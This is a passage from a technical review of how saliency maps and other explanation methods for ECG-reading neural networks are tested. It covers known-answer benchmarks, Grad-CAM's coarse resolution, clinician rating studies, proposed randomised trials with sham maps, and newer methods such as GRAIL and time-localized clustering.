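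None of these proofs establishes anything about the heart, and no proof about networks alone could. For example, someone has to observe bodies to learn whether thick heart muscle makes an R peak tall. Ragonesi and colleagues are therefore right that no formal framework covers the whole chain, but better mathematics of saliency maps would not fill this gap. Researchers instead construct tests in which they know part of the answer beforehand.

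### Networks that measure a wave

One such test uses a network trained to output a measurement instead of a diagnosis. If the network has learned to output the height of the P wave in lead V1, its map should highlight the P wave in that lead.

Wagner and colleagues trained networks to output the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in all 12 leads at once. The correct heights came from a commercial ECG analysis program developed at the University of Glasgow. They trained a shallow and a deep network for each of the three heights, which made six experiments. In each, they compared four methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM.

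They checked the leads and the timing separately. For the leads, they calculated what share of the relevance fell in the lead whose wave the network was measuring:

$$s^l = \frac{\lVert a^l_l \rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} \lVert a^l_i \rVert}$$

Here $a^l_i$ is the relevance over time in lead $i$ when the network outputs the height for lead $l$, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. A map spread evenly over the leads scores 1/12. To check the timing, they cut out each heartbeat, from 300 milliseconds before the R peak to 500 milliseconds after it, and averaged the relevance across leads and beats. A method passed if the relevance was highest around the wave the network was measuring.

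Wagner and colleagues report in their text that only the plain gradient passed in all six experiments. They write that Integrated Gradients and LRP gave the R peak the most relevance even when the network was measuring the P wave or the T wave, and that Grad-CAM behaved similarly. But according to the caption to the plots, all four methods gave the QRS complex more relevance than the wave being measured. If the caption is right, the plain gradient failed for the P and T waves too. They present the comparison as curves and box plots, without a score for each method that would resolve the conflict.

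Integrated Gradients and LRP would be expected to show this preference because their formulas multiply by the voltage. But some of the R peak's relevance may also be justified, because a network has to find a wave before it can measure it. Suppose a model finds the tallest sample in the beat, moves 300 milliseconds to the right and returns the voltage there as the height of the T wave. The R peak measures 1.2 millivolts and the T wave 0.3. Raising the R peak slightly does not change the output, so the plain gradient is zero there and marks only the T wave. But if we flatten the QRS complex, the T wave becomes the tallest point, the model reads the voltage 300 milliseconds beyond it, and the output falls from 0.3 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives the QRS complex a relevance of 0.3, the same as the T wave. Wagner and colleagues concede that a network might use the R peak to locate other waves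 in the beat, so they require only that the measured wave score highest. Both maps are faithful to the model, but the occlusion map fails this test because the QRS complex and the T wave tie.

The results for leads need a similar allowance. Integrated Gradients and LRP concentrated most strongly on the correct lead among the chest leads, while the plain gradient did best among the limb leads and varied less between recordings. All methods found the correct lead more reliably in the chest leads. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic that links the limb leads, and a calculation supports them. The aVF model with the smallest possible weights spreads its gradient over five limb leads. Its output is perfect and its gradient map is exact, but the share for aVF is only 25 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a model that reads aVF directly.

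After this test, Wagner and colleagues chose the plain gradient to explain their networks for heart disease. The test supports that choice for diseases that change the height of a wave. It supports it less strongly for left bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex, because none of the six networks measured a duration. Wagner and colleagues also write that the importance of the QRS width is difficult to determine from a map.

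Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, trained a residual network, a deep convolutional network whose layers have shortcut connections, to output both intervals and amplitudes. They compared nine saliency methods by altering the recordings according to each map, and separately asked medical experts to judge the maps. No method was consistently the best, although some were clearly inferior, and the best one depended on which quantity the network was measuring.

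That dependence makes sense because a network that measures a wave's height has to be sensitive near the top of the wave, where the voltage is high. In the invented model of the PR interval, the sensitive samples lay on the rising edges of the P wave and the QRS complex, where the voltage is still low. A formula that multiplies by the voltage therefore loses more of the evidence for the PR interval than for the height.

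The finding also weakens some earlier work from the same research group. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* presented Grad-CAM maps as a way to reveal how a network measures amplitudes and intervals, and to develop new ECG features. If the best method changes with the quantity being measured, Grad-CAM must be tested separately on amplitudes and intervals before its maps can support claims about both.

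Storås and colleagues recommend applying several methods and determining which suits the task. The known definition of an interval can guide the choice when a network measures intervals, but someone who produces nine different maps for a network that predicts a disease may keep the one that looks most sensible.

### Finding the abnormal beat

Recordings in which only some of the heartbeats are abnormal can also provide a known answer. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, used a public collection of single-lead recordings from 11,000 patients in which every beat is labelled. Their network classified segments of about eight seconds as either entirely normal or containing at least one premature beat, which arises early in the atria or ventricles, and was right about 90 per cent of the time. When a segment contains a premature beat,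 a good map should highlight it.

The team tested eleven saliency methods on recordings that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 90 per cent, about 3,270 per run, and averaged five runs. They used three measures:

- **Localisation score.** If the premature beats contain $n$ samples, take the $n$ samples with the highest relevance. Divide the number of samples that the two sets share by the number that belong to either.
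- **Pointing game.** Count how often the single most relevant sample lies in a premature beat.
- **Degradation score.** Calculate much the same perturbation measure as Baer and colleagues, replacing 16-sample windows by their average voltage.

| Method | Localisation | Pointing game | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
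| Gradient times input | 0.218 | 0.574 | 0.875 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.315 | 0.571 | 0.694 |
| Plain gradient | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Random map | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

Grad-CAM came first on all three measures, and Suh and colleagues conclude that it is the most appropriate method for ECGs. But nearly all of its lead over Integrated Gradients comes from the localisation score, which rewards maps that cover the whole beat. For example, a recording of 2,049 samples might contain one premature beat of 200 samples, with an abnormal QRS complex occupying 30 of them. A map that ranks those 30 samples first and the rest at random would score only about 0.12, while one that spreads its relevance over the entire beat, including the flat parts, would score 1. A cardiologist might well find the first map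 more informative.

Checking whether a map marks the labelled beat can also be the wrong test. A premature beat from the ventricles usually has a wide, misshapen QRS complex, so the evidence lies within the beat. A premature beat from the atria often has a normal QRS complex and stands out mainly because it comes early. A network that measures the time since the previous beat relies on the R peaks of both beats. The team placed the boundary between beats halfway between those peaks, so about half the relevance in a faithful map could fall outside the labelled beat. Separate scores for the two kinds of premature beat would show how much this matters, but the published scores combine them.

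The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation have identical results on every measure, to four decimal places in the original table. The two formulas normally give different maps in a network with rectifiers, so a match across five runs is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The software may have failed to apply the rule for Guided Backpropagation, in which case both rows describe the plain gradient. That would also distort the scores for Guided Grad-CAM.

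### Why Grad-CAM can come first and last

Grad-CAM did best in the test by Suh and colleagues and failed the one by Wagner and colleagues. In the Utrecht perturbation test, perturbing the samples it highlighted did the least damage. Its resolution explains much of the contradiction. Residual networks usually shorten a recording 32-fold by the last convolutional layer. If the networks followed that design, each Grad-CAM value covered 128 milliseconds in the test by Suh and colleagues, which used 250 readings per second, and 320 milliseconds in the test by Wagner and colleagues, which used a deeper network and 100 readings per second.

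At 75 beats per minute, a heartbeat lasts 800 milliseconds. A map with six values per beat can distinguish a premature beat from its neighbours, but one with only two or three cannot separate a P wave from an R peak 160 milliseconds later, whatever the network has learned. Arends and colleagues in Utrecht used single beats and a network that halved the length of its feature maps after every two of its 22 convolutional layers. If the network was built exactly as described, Grad-CAM could distinguish almost no positions within a beat.

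The plain gradient's results also conflict. It passed Wagner and colleagues' test and did well in Utrecht, but its degradation score here was less than half that of Integrated Gradients. The two perturbation tests altered the recordings in different ways. Arends and colleagues replaced samples with noisy values, which affects the network's output most where the gradient is large. Suh and colleagues averaged the voltage over 64 milliseconds, which mainly flattens the QRS complex and so favours maps that rank the tall waves highest. For example, a triangular complex 1 millivolt high and 80 milliseconds wide loses 0.4 millivolts at its peak, while a P wave of the same width and a tenth of the height loses 0.04. A flat, raised ST segment does not change.

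The comparisons support Grad-CAM for finding an abnormal beat in a long recording and the plain gradient for finding the wave whose height a network measures, although the caption leaves some doubt about the second result. They therefore do not establish a general ranking.

### Simulated hearts

A computer simulation seems to offer more than either kind of test, because researchers choose what is wrong with the heart. In the study of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, they knew the position of the extra pathway in every recording, but not which samples a network must use to find it. Moving the pathway changes the delta wave, the rest of the QRS complex and the timing in many leads at once. A network could locate the pathway from any sufficient part of this evidence, so a map that doesn't highlight the delta wave isn't necessarily wrong.

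A simulator could settle more if researchers changed one physiological parameter at a time. Let $\theta$ be such a parameter, for example the delay between atria and ventricles. For a small change in $\theta$, the chain rule gives the change in the network's output:

$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the plain gradient map. The second is the effect of the parameter on each sample, which researchers can obtain by running the simulation twice and subtracting one ECG from the other.

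The invented model of the PR interval shows why the second factor matters. Its gradient was +400 milliseconds per millivolt at the start of the P wave and −20 at the start of the QRS complex, so the P wave dominated the map. If the delay grows by 1 millisecond, the P wave stays the same and contributes 400 × 0 = 0. The QRS complex arrives 1 millisecond later, which lowers the voltage on its rising edge by 0.05 millivolts at any fixed time, so it contributes −20 × −0.05 = 1 millisecond. The measured interval grows by exactly the added delay, and all of that change comes from the QRS complex, where the map's colour is weaker.

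The same pair of ECGs would allow a cleaner perturbation test. Researchers could copy only the highlighted samples from the ECG with the longer delay into the original ECG and measure how much of the change in the network's output this reproduces. The replacement values would come from the same heart under a slightly different condition, not from a flat line or noise, although the copied stretches might leave small jumps at their edges. Researchers could also vary something that should not affect the output, such as the position of an electrode. If the output changed, the product of the two factors would show which samples were responsible.

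Even this would not always identify the cause. If thicker muscle and a closer electrode raised the R peak in V5 by the same amount and changed nothing else, neither a network nor a map could distinguish them. A simulator can at least reveal such cases before researchers base a theory on a highlighted peak. Limited realism is the other obstacle. Ragonesi and colleagues simulated one person's heart, and a network trained on patients' recordings might react to the unnatural smoothness of simulated ones.

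### Predictions with no accepted sign

Shaulian and colleagues consider interpretability particularly important when a network predicts something that doctors do not traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Known answers to test a map against are also scarcest for these predictions.

Networks can estimate from an ECG whether someone has cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, but their saliency maps are hard to check against a known answer. Storås and colleagues found that the best saliency method for a network that measures wave heights differs from the best one for a network that measures intervals, and nobody knows which of these the cirrhosis network more closely resembles. A test on wave heights therefore cannot show which method suits the cirrhosis network. Cardiologists cannot label the beats that indicate cirrhosis. A simulation would need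 equations for how liver disease alters the heart's electrical activity, and anyone who could write them would already have much of the explanation. Researchers can still alter the highlighted samples and see how the network's output changes, but this tests only whether the map reflects what the network uses.

As a partial solution, Wagner and colleagues withheld a known answer from the network. They trained it to recognise earlier heart attacks without telling it whether the damage was in the front or the lower wall of the heart. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide 1,952 recordings of heart attacks into two groups. The groups matched the true location in 90 per cent of cases when the algorithm used the saliency maps, 75 per cent when it used the heartbeats themselves and 61 per cent when it used the network's internal features. Always choosing the lower wall would have been right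 in 64 per cent. These results are a best case because the researchers selected the clustering settings that agreed best with the hidden labels, and no such labels would exist for an unknown subgroup.

They then studied such a case, a diagnosis of damage near the septum. The maps again fell into two groups, and in one of them a small R peak remained in leads V1 to V3. For the shallow network, 69 per cent of this group were women, compared with 53 per cent of all patients with the diagnosis, and the network gave these recordings a higher average probability of being normal (0.41) than of showing damage to the front wall (0.27). A closer look at ten recordings from women in the group found that they would count as normal variants by current standards, although the standards in use when the collection was made classed them as heart attacks. The maps identified which ECGs to read again, but the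 second reading provided the evidence that the old diagnosis was doubtful.

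## What clinicians can and cannot judge from a map

When there is no known answer to check a saliency map against, researchers usually propose asking doctors whether the map makes sense. In their 2025 comparison, Storås and colleagues recommend that developers of explanation methods work closely with medical experts. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) cites a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. Clinical experts took part in only 11 per cent of those studies, mostly to judge whether the highlighted points matched their own reading. In 43 per cent, researchers did not validate their explanations at all, and in 37 per cent they only compared them with the literature.

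Doctors can already buy software that shows saliency maps. Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* describes a feature that adds a heatmap to every positive result from the company's ECG reader. If negative results come without a map, the feature cannot help a doctor notice a heart attack that the network has missed.

Experts are the right people to judge whether a map is plausible, meaning that it matches their own reading. Researchers can also measure whether a map is useful by checking whether doctors make better decisions with it than without it. But doctors cannot judge whether a map is faithful to the network's calculation, because they see only the recording, the prediction and the map. If two networks gave the same prediction and the same map for an ECG, a doctor would have to rate both maps equally, even if only one reflected what its network had computed.

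In the 2025 comparison, the network measured intervals and wave heights, so the experts knew roughly where the evidence should lie. Their judgements of the nine saliency methods still disagreed considerably with the results of the perturbation test. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, since perturbation tests favour some formulas over others. But a team's choice of method could have depended on whether it consulted only experts or ran only the perturbation test.

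### Age and sex

Experts have even less basis for judging a saliency map when the network predicts something they cannot see in an ECG themselves. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate age, using recordings from a collection of more than 1.5 million Brazilian patients. On patients held back from training, its estimates were wrong by 8.4 years on average. Its errors were linked to mortality. After adjustment for age and sex, people whose estimated age was more than 8 years above their real age had a 79 per cent higher death rate than those whose estimates were within 8 years.

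The team tested whether doctors could see the ECG features behind the network's age estimates. Three doctors independently reviewed 134 pairs of normal ECGs, each pair from two people of the same age and sex, and tried to pick the ECG with the higher estimate. In most pairs, the network's estimate was more than 8 years too high for one person and more than 8 years too low for the other. The doctors' majority vote was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.12).

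The doctors' accuracy was 64.4 per cent in the first round, 62.2 per cent in the second and 45.5 per cent in the third. They were told the right answers only during the second round. These percentages correspond to about 77 correct answers out of 134, or 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 49 to 66 per cent. The doctors may therefore have had a slight ability at the task that the experiment was too small to confirm, and the fall after feedback could be chance. Ordinary measurements would not have helped them much. Among people with normal ECGs, the median P wave lasted 108 milliseconds whether the network overestimated or underestimated their age. The median QRS complex lasted 92 milliseconds in those whose age it overestimated and 90 in those whose age it underestimated.

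The doctors made these choices without saliency maps. For another 50 pairs, Lima and colleagues overlaid plain-gradient maps, with larger blue discs marking larger gradients, and asked the same three doctors which parts the maps often highlighted. Each independently named slow components such as the P and T waves. A separate analysis found that frequencies between 8 and 15 hertz contributed most, but it used the same kind of gradients, so it is not independent confirmation.

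The doctors could describe where the discs were, but they could not judge whether P and T waves are the right place to look for signs of age. They also did not repeat the choice between two ECGs with the maps in view. Repeating it would have been valuable because the correct answer in each pair was the network's own estimate, so better choices with the maps would have meant that the maps helped doctors predict what the network does.

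Doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from an ECG. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) used heat maps to explain a network that did so with 74 per cent accuracy. They hoped to build on *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, which had presented such maps as a source of new ECG features. Earlier work had linked sex to the downslope of the R wave.

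Two physicians with experience in general practice, internal medicine and endocrinology thought aloud in recorded interviews as they looked at Grad-CAM maps. They wrote separate assessments of 15 maps without knowing the patients' sex, then agreed on a joint verdict. Neither found that the maps consistently highlighted any feature of the waves, including the downslope of the R wave, and their confidence in the network fell. The selection should have favoured the maps, since the team produced all 919 from correct predictions, and the 15 came from the normal ECGs with the network's most confident predictions.

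The physicians had expected the maps to mark the same part of every QRS complex, but Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to do this, whatever the network had learned. The last convolutional layer had only five positions for a ten-second recording, so the team used the layer before it. Even with 25 positions, each would cover 400 milliseconds, several times the length of a QRS complex. Storås and colleagues also think the physicians' verdict was probably due to the explanation method rather than the network.

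The maps were almost uniformly dark for 93 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men. The physicians suggested that the network had learned male patterns and classified an ECG as female when it found none. Grad-CAM's formula could also explain the dark maps, because it discards evidence against the output being explained. If the team explained a single output that rises for men, the map would omit all evidence that the patient is a woman. Nobody can tell which explanation is right just by looking at the maps.

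### Ratings and preferences

Doctors are better able to judge maps for heart attacks. *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) tested maps for a network that detects infarctions caused by a blocked coronary artery. Three clinicians read 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. For each ECG, they first used the ordinary trace to judge how likely a blockage was, then saw the map and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3.

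Clinicians gave the maps an average score of 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness, which is closer to neutral than to the top of the scale. They rated their confidence in the network's predictions higher, at 1.71. That confidence may have come more from the predictions than from the maps, because the network was about as accurate as the clinicians (area under the curve of 0.872, compared with 0.855 for the clinicians). The clinicians made their diagnoses before they saw the maps, so the study measured their opinion of the maps, not whether the maps improved their diagnoses.

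The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when ST changes were obvious in other leads. Riek and colleagues attribute this to filters that combine the 12 leads. The clinicians' criticism is fair as a judgement of plausibility, but it does not show that the network missed the obvious changes. If the ST segment lies on the isoelectric line in lead I and 0.1 millivolts below it in aVL, the arithmetic of the limb leads means that it must be 0.2 millivolts above the line in II, III and aVF, as in a heart attack in the lower wall. A network could detect that elevation from I and aVL alone.

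*Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* surveyed five medical professionals in 2025 and found a more favourable view of saliency maps. All five preferred an illustration of a saliency map to a counterfactual display. A counterfactual ECG is a recording altered to change the model's prediction. The display showed the measured trace, an altered trace that the model would classify as normal, and an average trace of the arrhythmia.

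Several survey participants found the counterfactual display unclear because the arrhythmia looked unrealistic. Another said such displays would become chaotic with many leads. The survey therefore compared one clear display with one confusing display, and it measured preference, since participants did not have to diagnose anything. Its result is compatible with the sex-prediction study, because a doctor can prefer a format and still learn nothing from it. Some doctors may not need either format. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* reports interviews with 23 clinicians in England, who valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate.

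Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis*, also judge saliency maps useful, in their case for a network that distinguishes five fast heart rhythms. They interpret selected Grad-CAM maps in clinical terms and conclude that the maps reliably highlighted relevant regions, such as the rapid flutter waves of atrial flutter. They report no separate panel of readers and did not measure preference for the maps or diagnostic performance with them.

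Pantelidis and colleagues also examined the network's mistakes, which many such studies do not. In some recordings, the network misclassified the wide QRS complexes produced by a pacemaker as ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. In others it responded to noise, which they interpret as the network misreading the noise as extra P waves and therefore diagnosing flutter. The maps can support the observation that noise mattered, but the P-wave explanation is the researchers' own inference. They acknowledge that Grad-CAM shows where a network focuses but not why.

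### How expert review misleads

Gumpfer and colleagues criticise evaluations that depend on subjective judgement of isolated cases, and Arends and colleagues warn of confirmation bias when researchers pick favourable examples. Such examples are easy to find even among random maps, because the P wave, QRS complex and T wave together take up about 320 milliseconds of an 800-millisecond heartbeat. The highest point of a random map would therefore fall on one of these waves about 40 per cent of the time. A researcher with 100 random maps could choose from about 40 that make the network seem to use these waves.

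Many studies also show experts maps only for correct predictions. In practice, a doctor doesn't know which predictions are correct and may use the map to decide. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 patients, and the map looks plausible for 72 of those 80. If the map also looks plausible for 18 of the 20 wrong predictions, then 72 of the 90 predictions with plausible maps are correct. That is 80 per cent, the same accuracy the doctor could have assumed without a map. If the map looks plausible for only 6 of the 20, the figure rises to 92 per cent, and the map helps the doctor spot errors. A study limited to correct predictions would report 90 per cent plausibility in both cases. In a small comparison by Dobiczek and colleagues, maps agreed with experts at least as well when the network was wrong as when it was right, which is a reason not to assume that maps help doctors spot errors.

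Reviewers who helped build the model or label its data are also not independent. The cardiologist who reviewed Ragonesi and colleagues' maps had the right expertise but was a co-author. When reviewers have supplied the training labels, the network learns to reproduce their judgements, including their mistakes. For example, if a cardiologist habitually labels a harmless form of ST elevation, common in healthy young people, as ischaemia, the network learns to do the same, its map highlights the ST segment, and the cardiologist approves the map. Wagner and colleagues found that old labels can also contain such errors.

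Experts also tend to approve of maps that look familiar. The physicians in the sex-prediction study wanted to see the same mark on every QRS complex, and a map that only copied the voltage would have shown that pattern for any network.

An odd-looking map can be faithful. The arrhythmia network in the 2025 survey paper received one heartbeat at a time, from 200 milliseconds before the R peak to 400 milliseconds after it. It had to recognise premature atrial beats from a window that left out the previous R peak. In some cases, one of the maps appeared to highlight the remains of the previous beat at the edge of the window. A doctor might dismiss this as an artefact, but those remains are some of the only evidence of timing that the network could have used.

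### Accuracy with perfect markings

Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, measured doctors' performance as well as their preferences. At a hospital in Würzburg, 23 physicians each diagnosed nine ECGs: three without help, three with the relevant segments marked and three with a written diagnosis. The researchers told them that the help came from a very good but imperfect algorithm, but people had prepared it and it was always correct. An anaesthesiologist on the team graded the answers without knowing which kind of help each physician had received.

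| | ECG only | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

Only the written diagnosis produced a statistically significant gain. The markings drew the physicians' eyes to the right places, but looking at those places longer was not associated with higher accuracy. Many found the markings distracting and hard to ignore, and 14 of the 23 physicians preferred the written diagnosis.

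These markings were better than any real saliency map could be expected to be, so the small gain is discouraging. But each condition had only 63 usable readings, too few to detect a ten-point improvement reliably, so the result is not proof that marking fails. The physicians also never saw markings and a diagnosis together, although a saliency map normally accompanies a prediction. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest the combination might work better than either alone. Some physicians may have rejected a correct diagnosis because they could not find the evidence for it in the trace.

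### A study that would settle usefulness

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, call for randomised studies that compare doctors who receive only an AI prediction with doctors who also receive an explanation. This comparison is needed to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. One of its examples is a rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent in neurosurgical diagnosis with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps. If the AI's diagnoses were good, the maps may have contributed nothing to that rise.

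A decisive ECG study would also need a sham map, which looks genuine but does not explain the prediction it accompanies. Researchers could assign doctors at random to four groups:

| What the doctor sees | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| ECG only | Accuracy without help |
| ECG and prediction | Against ECG only: the effect of the prediction |
| ECG, prediction and real map | Against prediction alone: the effect of adding a map |
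| ECG, prediction and sham map | Against the real map: the effect of the map's actual content |

A suitable sham map would be one from another patient with the same predicted diagnosis, shifted and stretched to fit the current patient's heartbeat. It would colour plausible waves but contain no information about the current patient. If doctors did equally well with real and sham maps, any benefit would come from a general reminder of where to look, which a printed guideline could provide. A map from a network with random weights would contain even less information, but doctors might recognise it as noise.

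The clinicians who read the ECGs should have had no part in building the network or labelling its data, and they should not know that some maps are shams. The correct answers should come from a source other than the ECG, which for a blocked coronary artery means angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The main outcome should be a decision, such as whether to send the patient for immediate treatment to open the artery. A study can also collect ratings of trust and helpfulness, but they should not replace that outcome.

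Studies of whether a map helps doctors need to include wrong predictions and report results separately for right and wrong ones. Suppose a map raises doctors' accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent when the network is right, but lowers it from 50 to 30 per cent when the network is wrong, because the colours make the error more convincing. In a hospital where the network is right 90 per cent of the time, the map raises doctors' overall accuracy by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 percentage points. Where the network is right 80 per cent of the time, the change is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8 points, so the map makes doctors less accurate overall.

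Such a study would have to be much larger than those done so far. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 84 per cent, each group would need about 1,450 independent readings, for example 29 ECGs for each of 50 doctors. In practice it would need more, because readings by the same doctor resemble one another.

In 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested explanations of AI skin diagnoses on clinicians and laypeople. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that all the explanation methods made laypeople more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. According to Digital Health Insights, clinicians improved by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone and by 17.7 per cent with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations were text, so these results may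 not apply to heatmaps on an ECG.

*Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (2022) outlined a long-term test with technicians who check the quality of ECG recordings, but reported no results. The trial that comes closest to a decisive test is *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025), registered in October 2025. About 130 physicians and medical students were to diagnose ECGs first without help and then with an AI's probability of a heart attack. Half of them, chosen at random, would also see Grad-CAM highlights. The registry entry, last updated that month, contains no results.

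The trial tests participants' performance, because diagnostic accuracy is one of its two main outcomes. The other is agreement with the AI, which is desirable only when the AI is right. In the group with maps, agreement also includes the share of the participant's chosen leads that the map highlights, so a participant who copies the map scores well. The registered plan has no sham map, so if the Grad-CAM group diagnoses more accurately, the trial will show that adding coloured regions helped, but not whether the regions had to come from the network.

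## Explanations in waves, measurements and altered ECGs

Other kinds of explanation try to show what a saliency map leaves out, especially which property of a highlighted wave the network used. Arends and colleagues define six levels for comparing kinds of explanation and place saliency maps at level 1.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explanation | Atrial fibrillation: 97% |
| 1 | Localisation | A heatmap over the P wave in V1 |
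| 2 | Feature modulation | Shortening the PR interval makes the network more confident of a normal rhythm |
| 3 | Named features | ST elevation in V2 |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | ST elevation in the inferior leads, with opposite changes elsewhere, suggests a heart attack |
| 5 | Expert-level explanation | The same finding combined with the patient's history and the likely course without treatment |

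Arends and colleagues think altered ECGs and comparisons with example recordings could provide explanations at levels 2 and 3, but they tested neither. The levels rank explanations by how informative they are to a doctor, not by whether they are faithful to the network, so a language model could write a level 5 explanation for a network that had only detected a machine's electrical hum.

### Scoring whole waves

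*GRAIL* scores named parts of the heartbeat instead of single samples. It divides a beat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the isoelectric stretches, ideally along boundaries that cardiologists have marked. It describes each region by a few measurements, such as its average voltage, its slope, and the height and position of its peak. To remove a measurement, the method draws a replacement value from normal recordings. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, then generates a new wave that has this value and joins the trace on either side. A removed QRS complex is therefore replaced by a plausible normal one rather than a flat line.

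*GRAIL* divides the credit with Owen values, a form of Shapley values for inputs that come in groups. The measurements still join in random order, but all the measurements from one region must join before any from the next. Suppose a network returns 1 only if the R wave is tall, the QRS complex is wide and the T wave is inverted, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values give each measurement ⅓, and the QRS complex gets ⅔ because two measurements describe it. Owen values give the QRS complex and the T wave ½ each, so R-wave height and QRS width get ¼ each.

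The QRS complex had the highest total score in 31 of 40 premature beats from the ventricles. For one beat, the explanation also identified a raised average voltage in the QRS complex as the strongest evidence. This looks like level 3, but cardiologists recognise such beats by a wide, misshapen complex, and this run did not measure width. If the network used width, the explanation may have attributed some of its effect to average voltage, because a broad single peak has a higher average than a narrow one with dips on either side.

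*GRAIL* also offers a list of clinical measurements, which includes QRS width and the QT interval but not the PR interval. Each generated wave occupies the same stretch of time as the original, so a long PR interval stays about as long. Scoring regions therefore makes the map easier to read but doesn't solve the problem of durations.

The paper measures faithfulness by replacing parts of the beat and calculating the rank correlation between the scores of those parts and the resulting changes in the network's output. The next table compares *GRAIL* with the best of twelve other methods on two ECG datasets. The first combines two public collections, and the second, LUDB, comes from Lobachevsky University.

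| Dataset | Beats | Replacement in the test | GRAIL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined collections | 100 | Generated wave | 0.828 | 0.662 |
| Combined collections | 100 | Cruder replacement | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| LUDB | 20 | Generated wave | 0.657 | 0.463 |
| LUDB | 20 | Cruder replacement | 0.535 | 0.611 |

*GRAIL* leads only when the test removes evidence the same way *GRAIL* does, and 20 beats is a very small sample. It also depends on accurate region boundaries. When software marked the regions instead of cardiologists, *GRAIL*'s first score fell from 0.828 to 0.496, below ten of the other twelve methods, although those methods still used the cardiologists' regions.

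The generator estimates its own uncertainty poorly. If its estimates were right, a tenth of real voltages would fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted range, and likewise for every other tenth. The largest gap between the predicted and actual shares, ideally 0, was 0.23 for ECG beats with marked regions and reached 0.40 on artificial signals. *GRAIL* averages the network's output over many generated waves, so if those waves vary too much or too little, the average is taken over the wrong range of heartbeats.

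The method has the advantage that it can also score information outside the trace on the same scale. In a network that detects left ventricular hypertrophy from a patient's ECG, age and sex, average relevance was higher for age (1.66) than for the QRS complex (1.43), which a saliency map of the trace alone could not show.

*GRAIL* does not enforce the identities between leads, because it generates each lead from that lead alone. In a 12-lead ECG, it could replace the T wave in lead II but leave those in I and III unchanged, so that III no longer equals II − I. Its test with several leads avoided this problem by using only I, II and V1, which no identity links. V1 received 40 per cent of the relevance, I 37 per cent and II 24 per cent. The paper takes this as agreement with the usual voltage rule for hypertrophy, which uses V1 and not II, but the rule does not use lead I either. The score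 for lead I could also change if lead III replaced lead II in the input. Clinicians have not yet tested the explanations, but *GRAIL* plans a user study.

### Grouping the network's internal activity

In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) group similar moments of the recording instead of scoring the input. They stretched the feature maps from the last three blocks of a residual network to the same length, which gave a long list of numbers for each moment. A clustering algorithm then sorted moments with similar numbers into 20 groups. The explanation shows the ECG with each moment coloured by its group, and the colour is fainter where the grouping is less certain.

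The algorithm received no information about waves, but many groups matched parts of the heartbeat. In normal ECGs, separate groups covered the start, peak and end of the T wave. The method needs no reference input and does not multiply by the voltage, so it can also pick out flat stretches. In one group, 94 per cent of the moments fell between the T wave and the next P wave, yet the share of the recording that the group covered correlated with some of the predicted diagnoses.

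To check whether the groups preserved the information the network used, Boubekki and colleagues trained a second classifier only on the share of each recording that each group covered. It got 87 per cent of labels right, compared with 86 per cent for the network, and matched the network's output for 93 per cent. Accuracy is a lenient measure here because most diagnoses are absent from most recordings. A classifier trained on the raw voltages got 77 per cent of labels right but found only 17 per cent of the diagnoses that were present. The classifier trained on the groups found 60 per cent of them and the network found 68 per cent, so the groups kept much of the information but not all.

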